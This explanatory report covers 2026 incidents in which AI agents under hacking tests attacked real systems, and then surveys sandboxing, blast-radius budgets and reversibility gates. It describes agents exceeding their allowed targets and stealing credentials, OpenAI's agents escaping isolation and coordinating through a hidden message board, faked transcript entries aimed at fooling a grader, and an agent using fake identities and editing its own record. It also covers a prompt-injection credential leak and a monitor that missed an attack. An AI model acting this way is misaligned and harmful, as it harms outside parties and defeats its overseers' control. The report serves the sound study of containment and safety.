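Margulies would give a state that takes these precautions some leeway for effects that would otherwise be disproportionate. This rewards careful preparation, and a state under attack may have no better option. But the leeway covers harm that the precautions failed to prevent, and some of that harm may fall on people in countries outside the dispute.

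## What happened in 2026 when AI agents under test acted on real systems?

Before releasing an AI model, developers test how well it can hack to decide what safeguards it needs. A common test is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which an agent must break into a machine and retrieve secret data called the flag. Testers usually switch off the filters that stop the public version of a model from hacking, because they want to measure everything it can do. With the filters off, preventing harm depends on the test environment and the model's training.

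In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that agents had acted on systems belonging to outside parties during tests. Anthropic's exercises had an internet connection that nobody knew was open. OpenAI's agents got around the controls isolating them. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access.

### A malicious package on a public registry

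Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes a case in which Anthropic asked its model Claude Mythos 5 to break into a fictional company. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access and did not specify which systems the model could attack. A misconfiguration had left the internet connection open without the knowledge of Anthropic or Irregular, the outside firm that built the exercise.

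The model published a malicious software package on PyPI, the real public registry that supplies most Python software, expecting the fictional company to install it. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. One belonged to a security company that checks new packages for malware. The model had not encountered or targeted this company before. The package sent back the security company's credentials (passwords or keys), and the model used them to get into a live database.

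After PyPI removed the package, nobody could install it from the registry, but the model already had the credentials. A company can cancel stolen credentials once it knows about the theft, but it cannot retrieve anything an intruder has already copied. Anthropic notified the affected organizations in its three cases on July 27. Neither of the two it had reached by the time of its report had noticed anything.

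In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic said it believed that all 15 systems belonged to security vendors, which install new packages in isolated environments to examine them. These are some of the machines best prepared for a malicious package, and one still leaked its credentials. The model had done nothing to keep ordinary users from installing the package during that hour. Nobody at Anthropic stopped the model, and its session ran out of time while it was preparing another malicious package.

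### Anthropic's other three incidents

In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. In four runs of the exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company. Anthropic reported in July that the model had taken credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data, and called this the most serious impact it had found. Anthropic added in September that the model had also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

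The company could restore the deleted records if it had backups. The copied data was easier to deal with than data taken in an ordinary theft, because Anthropic, the agent's operator, wanted to help. Anthropic could tell the company what the agent had taken and could presumably delete its own copies.

In another exercise, an internal research model that could not reach its fictional target scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real. Anthropic was initially somewhat encouraged, because this was the newest of the three models. But when Anthropic later restarted the model from various points in the record, most of the reruns continued the attack, so the original stop may have been luck.

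In the fourth incident, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organizations' systems after failing to find a way to abort its task. Anthropic discovered this only in August, while collecting records for an outside review. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts of what its models had written and done, and found no other cases as serious.

An operator must know something is wrong before it can stop an agent, cancel credentials or warn a victim. The runs in these four incidents each lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and Anthropic acknowledged that real-time monitoring would have revealed the problem sooner.

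### From operational failure to recklessness

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model during a test, and alignment is whether a model reliably acts as its developers intend. Anthropic thought the models' mistake was arguably reasonable because they had been told to attack something and wrongly assured that everything they could reach was simulated.

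On September 9, Anthropic reached a harsher conclusion. It now described the models' faults as biased reasoning, meaning a tendency to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet, and recklessness, meaning a willingness to take harmful actions to finish the task. The company said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on their own statements.

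The new conclusion relied partly on experiments with Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each output from the package incident without the rest of the record. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized signs of a real system in its written reasoning for only about 1% of its actions. The evidence was therefore good enough for the model to interpret correctly when it saw each output alone.

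Anthropic also restarted the model from just before it committed to publishing the package, and added signs that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model said the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead with publishing in around 45% of reruns, about the same rate as without the signs. An explicit statement that it was dealing with a live host on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the original route, but in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish.

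Reminding the model which systems it was allowed to attack worked well for a short time. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns after the reminder.

Other AI models graded most of the results in these experiments, and each rerun began with a record in which the model was already misbehaving, which may have encouraged it to continue. The differences between conditions are therefore more trustworthy than the exact percentages. Still, the September account is more convincing than the July one, because it draws on more evidence and because Anthropic had a strong incentive to prefer the July explanation, which blamed a misconfigured test.

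Opus 4.7 did recognize that the company was real, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable and had the right name. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

The package incident also shows a weakness in using AI to supervise AI. Margulies had recommended a second system to watch an autonomous cyber agent. In testing, Anthropic found that a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed this incident, because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. A separate set of monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably caught the behavior.

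In the *System Card* (2026) for its next models, released on September 1, Anthropic had already raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned behavior from "very low" to "low", citing the incident disclosures.

METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate all four incidents, with access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. It does not appear to have published its findings by early December. In October, METR staff published a separate review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, but mainly because its models' capabilities were limited. They worked only from Anthropic's own report, so their review is not an independent check on what happened in the incidents.

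### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other organizations. Most of the detail comes from two reports published on August 26. One is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The other is by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, who spent six days at OpenAI examining the records.

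OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness. It intended to isolate the agents from one another and the internet, but it let them install software from an internal package service. Agents found ways to leave messages for one another on this service and to reach the internet through it.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the resulting message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

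Many of these agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents had already worked out how to produce the correct flags without solving the tasks, and submitting those flags would have earned them full marks. But they wrongly believed that an automated grader would also check how they had obtained the flags, so they looked for information about the grader.

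The instructions clearly limited each agent to the specified weakness, and many agents recognized that they were not allowed to attack Hugging Face. "This is arguably unauthorized," one wrote in its reasoning. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack anyway because they expected it to help the group's research into cheating and were generally inclined to help other agents.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. They also broke into a program that another company's customer was running in the cloud, and into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

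The attack ended in stages, and no one has established that OpenAI deliberately caused any of the early ones. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators the investigators had identified. The investigators suspect that an outside process killed them but do not know what it was. On July 13, Hugging Face locked out the rest. OpenAI's monitoring did not raise the alert that led the company to the attack until July 19. By then, agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

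Stopping individual agents had limited effect because the message board remained after they were gone. One agent passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget, and the newer agent then coordinated hundreds of others. Some agents also set up automatic processes that sent information back to the board after their runs ended.

In early July, after the agents' activity had caused an outage, OpenAI rebuilt the package service. The rebuild erased an earlier message board, although the people in charge of the response did not know about the board or understand its significance. By July 8, agents had built another. OpenAI says an internal team had noticed in late May, more than a month before the attack, that agents were using a board.

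Hugging Face could cut off access and replace stolen credentials. The copied data was harder to deal with, because some agents had put private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. Strangers could have downloaded it, though OpenAI does not say whether anyone did.

Reversing an agent's actions also requires an accurate record of them. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that the investigators examined contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The faked entries they found were small tests aimed at fooling the grader. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out more extensive, undetected faking.

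They also had to rely heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long, so their figures are approximate. OpenAI's report is consistent with the general picture, but it is not fully independent confirmation because it is partly based on their work.

### AISI's tests with an open internet connection

AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes a hacking exercise in which AISI deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools and so that the test would reflect what a capable human attacker could do. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, each trying to retrieve protected data from a simulated network.

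AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organizations, in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that the Mythos 5 actions came from nine of that model's 43 runs, or about 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions came from one of its 35 runs, or about 3%, and the other five models took none in their 44 runs.

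These rates are a poor guide to how often the behavior would arise independently. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for using accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them, so the behavior in one run could lead to more of it in later runs.

In the most serious sequence of actions, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to pressure a maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes the project accepts, to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code.

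No agent escaped AISI's sandbox or tried to. The sandbox protected AISI's other systems from the agents, as designed, but it did not protect anyone on the internet. Only the agents' own behavior limited their effects there, and their instructions did not tell them to leave outsiders alone.

AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on July 28, three days after the behavior began. They ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour. AISI then worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had contacted. The cleanup was fairly thorough, but it could not undo the deception of people who had already read the messages or recover the time maintainers had lost.

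AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that several attempts had failed narrowly, and because people were vigilant. If the maintainer had approved the code, it could have reached the project's users, and each of them would have had to act to contain it.

The exercise was partly at fault, because in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could succeed only by exceeding the intended limits. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

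AISI later recreated the exercise in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often justified its attacks with invalid arguments that the people involved were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that attacking would harm real people. The problem was especially pronounced in Mythos 5, but the researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

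### Failures of accuracy or of containability?

In every one of these incidents, the agents acted on systems or people that the testers had not meant them to touch. OpenAI's agents also broke an explicit rule about how to solve their tasks. Behavioral accuracy includes acting on the right things, so none of the incidents is a clear example of correct behavior with uncontainable effects.

Anthropic's change of assessment does not affect this classification. Even if the agent had honestly mistaken a real company for a fictional one, as the July account said, it would still have attacked the wrong company. The change matters more for deciding what to fix, because an honest mistake calls for accurate instructions and a properly configured test, while recklessness also calls for changes to the model's training.

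An agent that left outsiders alone would have done no harm in any of these tests, even with an open connection. This does not show that accuracy is the only requirement, because a similar argument works for containment. Anthropic wrote in September that its incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been isolated as intended. In the same passage it wrote that "Claude should behave appropriately when other layers fail".

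The two statements are compatible. If either good isolation or good behavior would have prevented the harm, then the harm could happen only if both failed. This is a reason to want both, but it does not show that an agent that already behaves correctly also needs containable effects.

How far isolation can make up for bad behavior depends on whether the agent can defeat it. Anthropic's boundary failed because of a human mistake, before the agent did anything. In Anthropic's simulation of a misconfigured exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%. If such mistakes affected one exercise in 100, the boundary would fail and the model would be willing to take such an action in about 0.8% of exercises with Mythos 5 and 0.3% with the newer models. Making a tenth as many configuration mistakes would reduce even Mythos 5's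 rate to about 0.08%.

The multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent. OpenAI's agents broke through their boundary, so their behavior affected whether the isolation held. A sandbox that contains a cooperative agent may not contain hundreds of agents sharing ways around it. The rates measured in simulation are also uncertain, because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true in Anthropic's version.

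AISI now treats containment as a separate requirement, at least for tests. In October, AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm by models "regardless of whether they behave as expected", and it investigated the models' alignment separately. Its reason is that a capable model may misbehave. This reason supports containment as a backup for accuracy, and would not by itself justify restricting an agent that everyone could trust to act correctly.

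The spread of the PyPI package, like the file published in a public repository, suggests another reason to treat containability as a separate requirement from behavioral accuracy. Even a harmless package, published exactly as a developer asked, could have run on strangers' systems before anyone withdrew it. The malicious one ran on 15 such systems in about an hour.

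## How can an agent's effects be bounded before it acts?

Computer scientists studied how to bound untrusted programs long before AI agents existed. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who gives confidential data to a program that somebody else owns. The program can harm the customer by failing to perform as advertised or by leaking the data to its owner. Lampson called preventing the leak the confinement problem.

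Bad output gives the customer evidence for a complaint, whereas a leak usually leaves no sign. Lampson knew of no general technical way to ensure good performance other than certifying the program. But confinement is a constraint imposed on a program when it runs, so it can work even if nobody has checked the program. This is an early version of the distinction between accuracy and containability.

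The simplest rule is total isolation, which forbids a confined program from calling any other program. Lampson thought this "quite impractical" because it rules out even ordinary requests to the operating system. He proposed letting a confined program call others that were either trusted or also confined. Even then, a program could leak data through channels it needs. For example, it could encode some of the customer's data in the bill, which the service's owner has to see. Restricting the bill's format would reduce the leak to a few bits or tens of bits. Closing every channel could take a lot of resources, so a customer who could tolerate some leakage might choose only to limit the amount.

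An AI agent is harder to confine than Lampson's program, which only had to return an answer. The agent's user wants it to have effects, so it may need to send email, install software or change a database.

### The layers of a sandbox

Developers usually combine several limits. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes five nested layers, each bounding something different.

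| Layer | What it bounds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Process isolation | Which programs and parts of the operating system the agent's code can use | Anything the agent does through approved tools |
| File isolation | Which files the agent can read, change or delete | Damage to files it may change |
| Network limits | Which outside services it can reach | Everything those services allow |
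| Rate limits | How many actions it can take in a given time | A single harmful action |
| Spending caps | How much it can cost its operator | Harm that costs little |

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three products that limit file and network access in different ways. In the claude.ai chat service, code that Claude runs stays in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers and cannot reach the user's files. Claude Code, a programming agent, works on the user's computer in a sandbox that lets it read files but write only in its workspace, and that blocks network access by default. Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, which can reach only folders the user has shared. The user can make a folder read-only, or let the agent change files but not delete them.

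File and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that without network limits, a compromised agent could send private files to an attacker, and without file limits, it could get around the network limits.

A person could instead approve each action, but people stop paying attention. Users of Claude Code approved about 93% of its requests for permission. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing cut the number of requests by 84%, because the agent no longer had to ask before acting inside the sandbox.

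*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's blast radius, the set of things it could affect at worst, depends on its credentials, file permissions, network routes and tools, and that a warning in the prompt removes none of this access. In one case it discusses, an agent that had deleted a live database needed no further permission to delete the backup. The usual remedy is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its current task requires, and only for as long as the task requires it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends this to developers, organizations that deploy agents and cloud providers.

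Limits on access also help when someone has fooled the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a routine-looking prompt that included instructions to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. The agent followed its user's instructions, but it was inaccurate because the employee never meant to leak anything. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outgoing traffic would have prevented the leak.

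Isolation can make an agent harder to monitor. Companies testing Claude Cowork found that the virtual machine that isolates the agent also kept out the security software they use to monitor their computers. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but logs are less useful than live monitoring for stopping an agent mid-task.

### Approved destinations

Most network limits use an allowlist, a list of addresses the agent may contact. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) notes that this filter can check where a connection goes but not what it carries, so allowing an address gives the agent access to the whole service behind it.

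An outside report showed Anthropic that a malicious file in a user's folder could lead Claude Cowork to upload the user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter allowed the upload because Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work. "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated," the company wrote. It now treats allowing an address as permitting everything the agent can do there, and its filter accepts only requests that carry the session's own credentials.

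*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) gives the general condition that a sandbox is effective only if every relevant effect must pass through it. An upload to an approved service passes through the sandbox, but its later effects on that service do not.

### Rate limits and spending caps

An agent can do a lot of damage by repeating a permitted action. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a design for agents that manage cloud systems, which limits each agent's tool calls, changes in a given period, computing and spending. These limits are aimed at agents stuck in loops, which the paper describes as the most likely harm in practice because they need no attacker. Permissions also vary by environment. An agent can read live systems freely but needs approval to change them and is not allowed to delete anything there.

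*Agent Contracts* (2026) rates limits on an agent's calls, repetitions and time as fully enforceable, because software can track them and stop the agent. It rates cost ceilings as only approximately enforceable, because the exact price of a model's response is not known until the response is complete.

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases, from 21 software projects, of agents overrunning their budgets. The cases come from public complaints, so they don't show how common overruns are. To stay under a cap, a program has to reserve an estimated cost before each call, and Khan's default estimate set aside four to six times what the calls cost. The estimate also cannot reliably cover calls to models whose hidden reasoning is billed.

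A spending limit can also fail when sub-agents work in parallel. Suppose $10 is left and two sub-agents check the balance at the same moment. Each sees enough for an $8 task, so both start, and together they spend $16. In Khan's tests, a badly coordinated counter overspent in all 30 runs, while three properly coordinated ones never did.

Even a perfect spending cap mainly protects the operator's bank account. Deleting a database may cost less than a cent.

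### A budget for blast radius

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proposes a budget for potential damage. The organization gives each resource, such as a database or an email service, a blast-radius score between 0 and 1. By default the score is

score = 0.4 × breadth + 0.4 × irreversibility + 0.2 × sensitivity,

where breadth reflects how many people or systems the resource affects. Sending external email rates 0.7 for breadth, 1.0 for irreversibility because nobody can recall it, and 0.5 for sensitivity, which gives 0.28 + 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.78. A user's calendar entry scores 0.14 and a production database 0.88.

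An agent also has a permitted scope and a ceiling on its total use. It may touch a resource only if the resource is in its scope and the score fits the budget it has left. Its maximal blast radius is the set of all such resources:

BR = R ∩ {r : blast(r) ≤ C − U}

Here R is the set of resources in scope, blast(r) is the score of resource r, C is the ceiling, and U is the amount already used.

Suppose an agent has a ceiling of 0.5 and has used 0.2, so it has 0.3 left. Its scope contains resources that score 0.1, 0.25 and 0.4. The 0.4 resource exceeds what is left, so the agent may not use it. It may use either of the other two but not both, because together they score 0.35. If it uses the 0.25 resource, only 0.05 remains, which is too little for any of the three.

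The default scores may be awkward for ordinary work. An external email scores 0.78, so an agent with a ceiling of 0.5 could never send one. Raising the ceiling to 0.78 would allow one email, but would also let the agent touch a customer's personal record, which scores 0.72, if the record were in its scope. If each email counts separately, ten would need a ceiling of 7.8.

### Why a sub-agent cannot reach further than its parent

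Agents often delegate parts of a task to sub-agents, and each delegation could widen what the whole system can reach. Muruaga proves that, under certain assumptions, a sub-agent's maximal blast radius is never larger than its parent's.

The proof compares a sub-agent's scope and remaining budget with its parent's. The sub-agent's scope is the overlap between its parent's scope and that of its own role, so it contains nothing that the parent's lacks. Its ceiling, C, is no higher than the parent's, and it inherits the parent's used budget as the minimum for its own, U, so its remaining budget, C − U, cannot be larger. Any resource that is within the sub-agent's scope and remaining budget is therefore also within the parent's. The same argument applies to every further delegation.

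In the example, Muruaga's default would give a sub-agent 70% of its parent's ceiling, or 0.35. The sub-agent would inherit the 0.2 already used, leaving 0.15, so it could use only the 0.1 resource. An attacker who took over the sub-agent would face the same limit.

The sub-agent needs to inherit the parent's record of what has been used. If its record started empty, it would have the full 0.35 available, more than the parent's remaining 0.3, and could use both the 0.1 and the 0.25 resource, which the parent could not. The record also has to stay current if the parent continues to use resources after delegating.

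### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem requires the scores to be consistent but not correct. If an administrator mistakenly scores the production database at 0.05 instead of 0.88, the agent in the example could still use it after spending all but 0.05 of its budget. The theorem would hold, since the sub-agent still could not reach further than its parent, but the budget would no longer usefully limit the damage. Muruaga writes that the particular values affect only how tight the bound is. This is true of the proof, but it understates how much an organization relies on those values.

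The guarantee covers what the agent touches but not what outsiders then do with it. Suppose the agent can edit a web page, and an administrator scores the page at 0.14, the same as a calendar entry, because it is one page and easy to change back. If the page is public, strangers can copy whatever the agent writes, just as outsiders downloaded the PyPI package. Rating the page 1.0 for breadth, 1.0 for irreversibility and 0.5 for sensitivity would raise its score to 0.9. An agent with 0.3 left may edit the page at the lower score but not at the higher one.

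The method can represent this danger, as the high score for external email shows, but only if the person assigning scores foresees it. Each channel's score is also fixed, so an external email apologizing to a customer gets the same score as one leaking the customer list. Muruaga leaves checking the contents of individual actions to other tools.

In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) tries to capture some downstream effects by counting what other agents might do in response. If an agent can write a document that another agent reads before approving payments, the payments may count as part of the first agent's reach. The method is deliberately cautious because it counts possible influence whether or not any occurs. It also requires a list of what every agent can read and write, which a company can compile for its own agents but not for strangers who read a public page.

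The theorem compares a sub-agent with its own parent, so it doesn't limit the combined effect of many agents working in parallel. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated 50 purchasing agents, each allowed to place orders of up to $50,000, at a company with a $250,000 limit on exposure to unrecoverable loss. A price alert gave all of them a reason to buy at once. Every order passed its individual check, but the company exceeded its limit in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average, and the factor rose to 48 in simulations with a thousand agents.

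A shared budget that reserved each order's likely loss before approving it kept every run within the limit. It approved all the routine orders but only about 14% of those in the rush. Halting all the agents once losses reached the limit was less effective. With instant information, losses ended at 1.03 times the limit, but with a delay they reached 2.2 times because the purchases had already gone through. This supports bounding irreversible actions before they happen rather than relying on a stop afterward.

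Charging actions at the wrong rates also weakens this budget. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler distinguish a limit on the charges recorded in the ledger, which software can enforce, from a limit on actual losses, which depends on charging each action correctly. Their system charges an action it cannot identify at the highest matching rate. That is a sensible default for unfamiliar channels, but it doesn't help if someone has mistakenly assigned a public channel to a low-rate category.

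### How well the boundaries hold

Capable models have broken out of some sandboxes, both in tests that weakened the sandbox on purpose and in the course of ordinary tasks.

Errors in the rules may be as important as weaknesses in the sandbox. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviewed 39 papers and found that every enforcement method assumed the rules had an honest author and did not address mistakes in writing them. One of the papers tested 1,709 published lists of forbidden commands and found that between 69% and 98.6% were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass. Similarly, the widely used isolation software at Anthropic held up, but the network filter the company had built itself failed.

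Muruaga tested the blast-radius budget as part of a full authorization system. To simulate an agent that was already compromised, Muruaga inserted an attacker's action into the agent's work. Attempts to steal data succeeded 75% to 100% of the time without the system, depending on the setting, and never with it. The system also reduced the success rate from 38.6% to 4.0% for attempts to destroy data, and from 90.5% to 12.1% for attempts to manipulate records or schedules.

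Most of this improvement came from rules against dangerous combinations, such as reading confidential documents and then emailing an outsider, and from checking each action against the declared task. The results are therefore weak evidence for the blast-radius budget itself. The results also depended on the rules being complete. In a separate benchmark, removing one forbidden combination from the rules raised the rate of successful data theft from 0% to 39.9%. Even with all the rules in place, attacks in that benchmark that needed only one permitted action succeeded 60.4% of the time.

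### What containment costs

The computing overhead can be very small. Wang and Zheng (2026) report in *Sandlock* that their sandbox adds about five milliseconds when a program starts and had no measurable effect on throughput in their test. Muruaga's authorization check took 0.24 milliseconds or less in 99% of cases on an otherwise idle computer. IsolateGPT, an older system in Rashidi's review, isolates an agent's components from one another and added less than 30% to the running time of most requests.

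Lost usefulness is usually a bigger drawback. Muruaga's system lowered agents' task completion rate by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve some of the blocked actions. *SPA* (2026) tested stricter rules on how information from untrusted sources may flow into an agent's actions. In one comparison, the rules stopped all four attacks that had succeeded out of 949, but cut the task completion rate from 53% to 29%. That is a poor trade, although in other tests the same rules lowered the attack success rate by about 25 to 35 points in three of four settings.

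In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured how much ordinary corporate restrictions hinder coding agents. They ran twelve agents on 89 tasks, first with administrator rights and an open internet connection, then as ordinary users. At the strictest level, the agents could also reach only a fixed list of internet addresses, could write only to a few folders, and could not gain further privileges.

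At the strictest level, every agent's success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and its cost per task rose, by 16% to 167%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success but the largest increase in cost. Each agent attempted each task three times, so the ranking of individual agents is uncertain. The study did not measure how much security the restrictions added.

Seven tasks were impossible under the strictest rules. On the other 82, average success fell from 72.5% to 66.9% when agents lost administrator rights, and to 65.1% under the strictest rules. Removing administrator rights, a basic precaution, caused about three-quarters of the loss. All the remaining restrictions together lowered success by less than two percentage points.

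The agents rarely gave up when the rules blocked them. In two tasks that the researchers studied closely, nearly all the extra cost came from workarounds, such as building a tool from its source code because the agent could not download it. These workarounds stayed within the rules but made successful runs longer and more expensive.

The losses were mostly in tasks whose standard solution no longer worked under the restrictions. Success on 32 such tasks fell from 70.3% to 54.5%, while success on the 50 tasks whose standard solution still worked hardly changed. An operator can therefore estimate much of the loss in advance by running known solutions under the proposed rules and seeing which fail.

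## Which of an agent's actions can be undone afterwards?

Operators may count on undoing an agent's mistakes if they can't limit it tightly, or if tight limits would prevent tasks they want done. According to *POLAR* (2026), which describes a system for blocking agents' risky tool calls, planning research traditionally counts an action as reversible if further actions can restore the starting state. By this definition, an agent that posts a customer list on a public website and then deletes the post has reversed its action, even though anyone who read the list in the meantime still knows what was in it.

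### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi use a stricter definition that also depends on who has seen the change and who can restore the earlier state. They sort tool calls into five classes.

| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Act freely | Looking up a database record |
| R1, restorable | The agent or its user can restore the earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify | Editing a private file after saving a copy |
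| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable equivalent at a limited, predictable cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance | Creating a database table |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes another person, an outside organization or open-ended effort | Ask every time | Closing a browser tab that may hold unsaved text |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or compensate for it | Never act without a person's authorization | Sending a document to outsiders |

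R1 requires that someone recorded the earlier state in full, that the agent or its user can restore it without help, and that no outsider has received the changed version or acted on it. An activity log may meet only the first condition. For example, it could show exactly what a deleted record contained but give the agent no way to restore it.

The classifier looks up each call in a registry of 536 tools. A tool starts with the class of its broadest possible effect, and rules can lower the class for narrower calls. For example, a tool that accepts any database command might start at R4, with a rule that puts simple lookups at R0. The rule has to match a specific safe form, because a command that begins with the word for reading data may still change something. If a call has several effects, the highest class applies. An unrecognized call is normally R4.

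A gate then decides whether to ask a human. By default, it asks before every R2, R3 or R4 call and leaves the agent's existing permissions in force for R0 and R1. The agent's earlier actions can also affect a call's class. Once an agent has read data, any later call that could send data out becomes R4, unless it goes only to approved destinations. An operator can lower some calls to R1 by having the system save a copy first, but if the save fails, the original class applies. Saving a copy cannot lower the class of a disclosure.

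In the registry, 333 of the tools (62%) are in R0, meaning they can't change anything, and 115 (21%) are in R4, meaning their effects are irreversible. R4 accounts for more than half of the 203 tools that can change something, and only 31 are in R1. These figures don't reflect how often agents use each tool, and irreversible calls made up less than 1% of Anthropic's sample.

### Comparing the gate with simpler rules

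Many tools already have labels that a gate could use. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, lets developers mark a tool as read-only, as destructive, or as dealing with the outside world. Waghmare and Sufi converted these labels into their own classes for the 481 tools whose labels they could verify. The resulting class differed from the one in the registry for 118 tools, about a quarter. It was higher for 85 and lower for 33.

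Some of the difference is unavoidable because no combination of labels translates into R2. Even so, with the labels alone, the gate would skip approval for 20 tools that need it according to the registry and request approval for 41 that don't. For ten tools, the labels implied no effect while the registry classed the tool as irreversible. The comparison can't establish which is right, because the registry is still a draft and Sufi disagreed with about half of the ratings in the review.

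The researchers applied the gate to 2,158 recorded runs by one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to see when the gate would have required a human check. In 949 of the runs, testers had planted malicious instructions in material the agent read. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could link 29 of these successes to a particular action. The gate would have required a check before all 29 actions, compared with 18 under a simpler rule based only on whether a call reads or writes. All 11 extra cases depended on treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak, and when the researchers treated such visits as ordinary reading, the gate also caught 18.

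In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the gate would have requested approval 1,904 times, only nine more than the simpler rule. Both rules request approval often. Of the 770 ordinary runs in which the agent originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request under the gate. A person who gets a request in most tasks may approve a harmful action out of habit. The replay can't test this because it counts requests but doesn't simulate answers.

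### Weighing reversibility against damage

The five classes deliberately leave out how much harm an action might do. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) considers both reversibility and harm in GuardedAct, a system for repairing online services. When a service fails, a language model proposes several repairs, such as restarting the service or returning to an earlier configuration. GuardedAct tries each repair in a simulated copy of the system and estimates its blast radius. For each service within three links of the repaired one, it multiplies the service's share of traffic by the fraction of simulated time the service would be slow or failing, then adds up the results.

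GuardedAct uses this estimate to calculate a rollback confidence:

RC = 1 − (B / Bmax) × (1 − r)

B is the repair's simulated blast radius, Bmax is the largest blast radius among the proposed repairs, and r is the repair's reversibility, from 0 to 1. Cai and colleagues set r for each type of repair using 30 past recoveries that people had labeled, giving 0.9 to returning to an earlier configuration and 0.1 to a restart. By default, GuardedAct carries out a repair without review if the repair's rollback confidence is at least 0.6.

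Suppose a configuration change and a restart each have half the largest blast radius. The configuration change scores 1 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.95 and runs automatically. The restart scores 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55 and goes to a human. If the restart's blast radius were only a tenth of the largest, it would score 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.91 and run automatically, even though it would be just as hard to reverse.

Letting an agent take an irreversible action without human approval is often sensible. Restarting a minor service that little else depends on does little harm, and waiting for approval prolongs the outage. Requiring approval for every irreversible action would also lead people to approve more requests without thinking.

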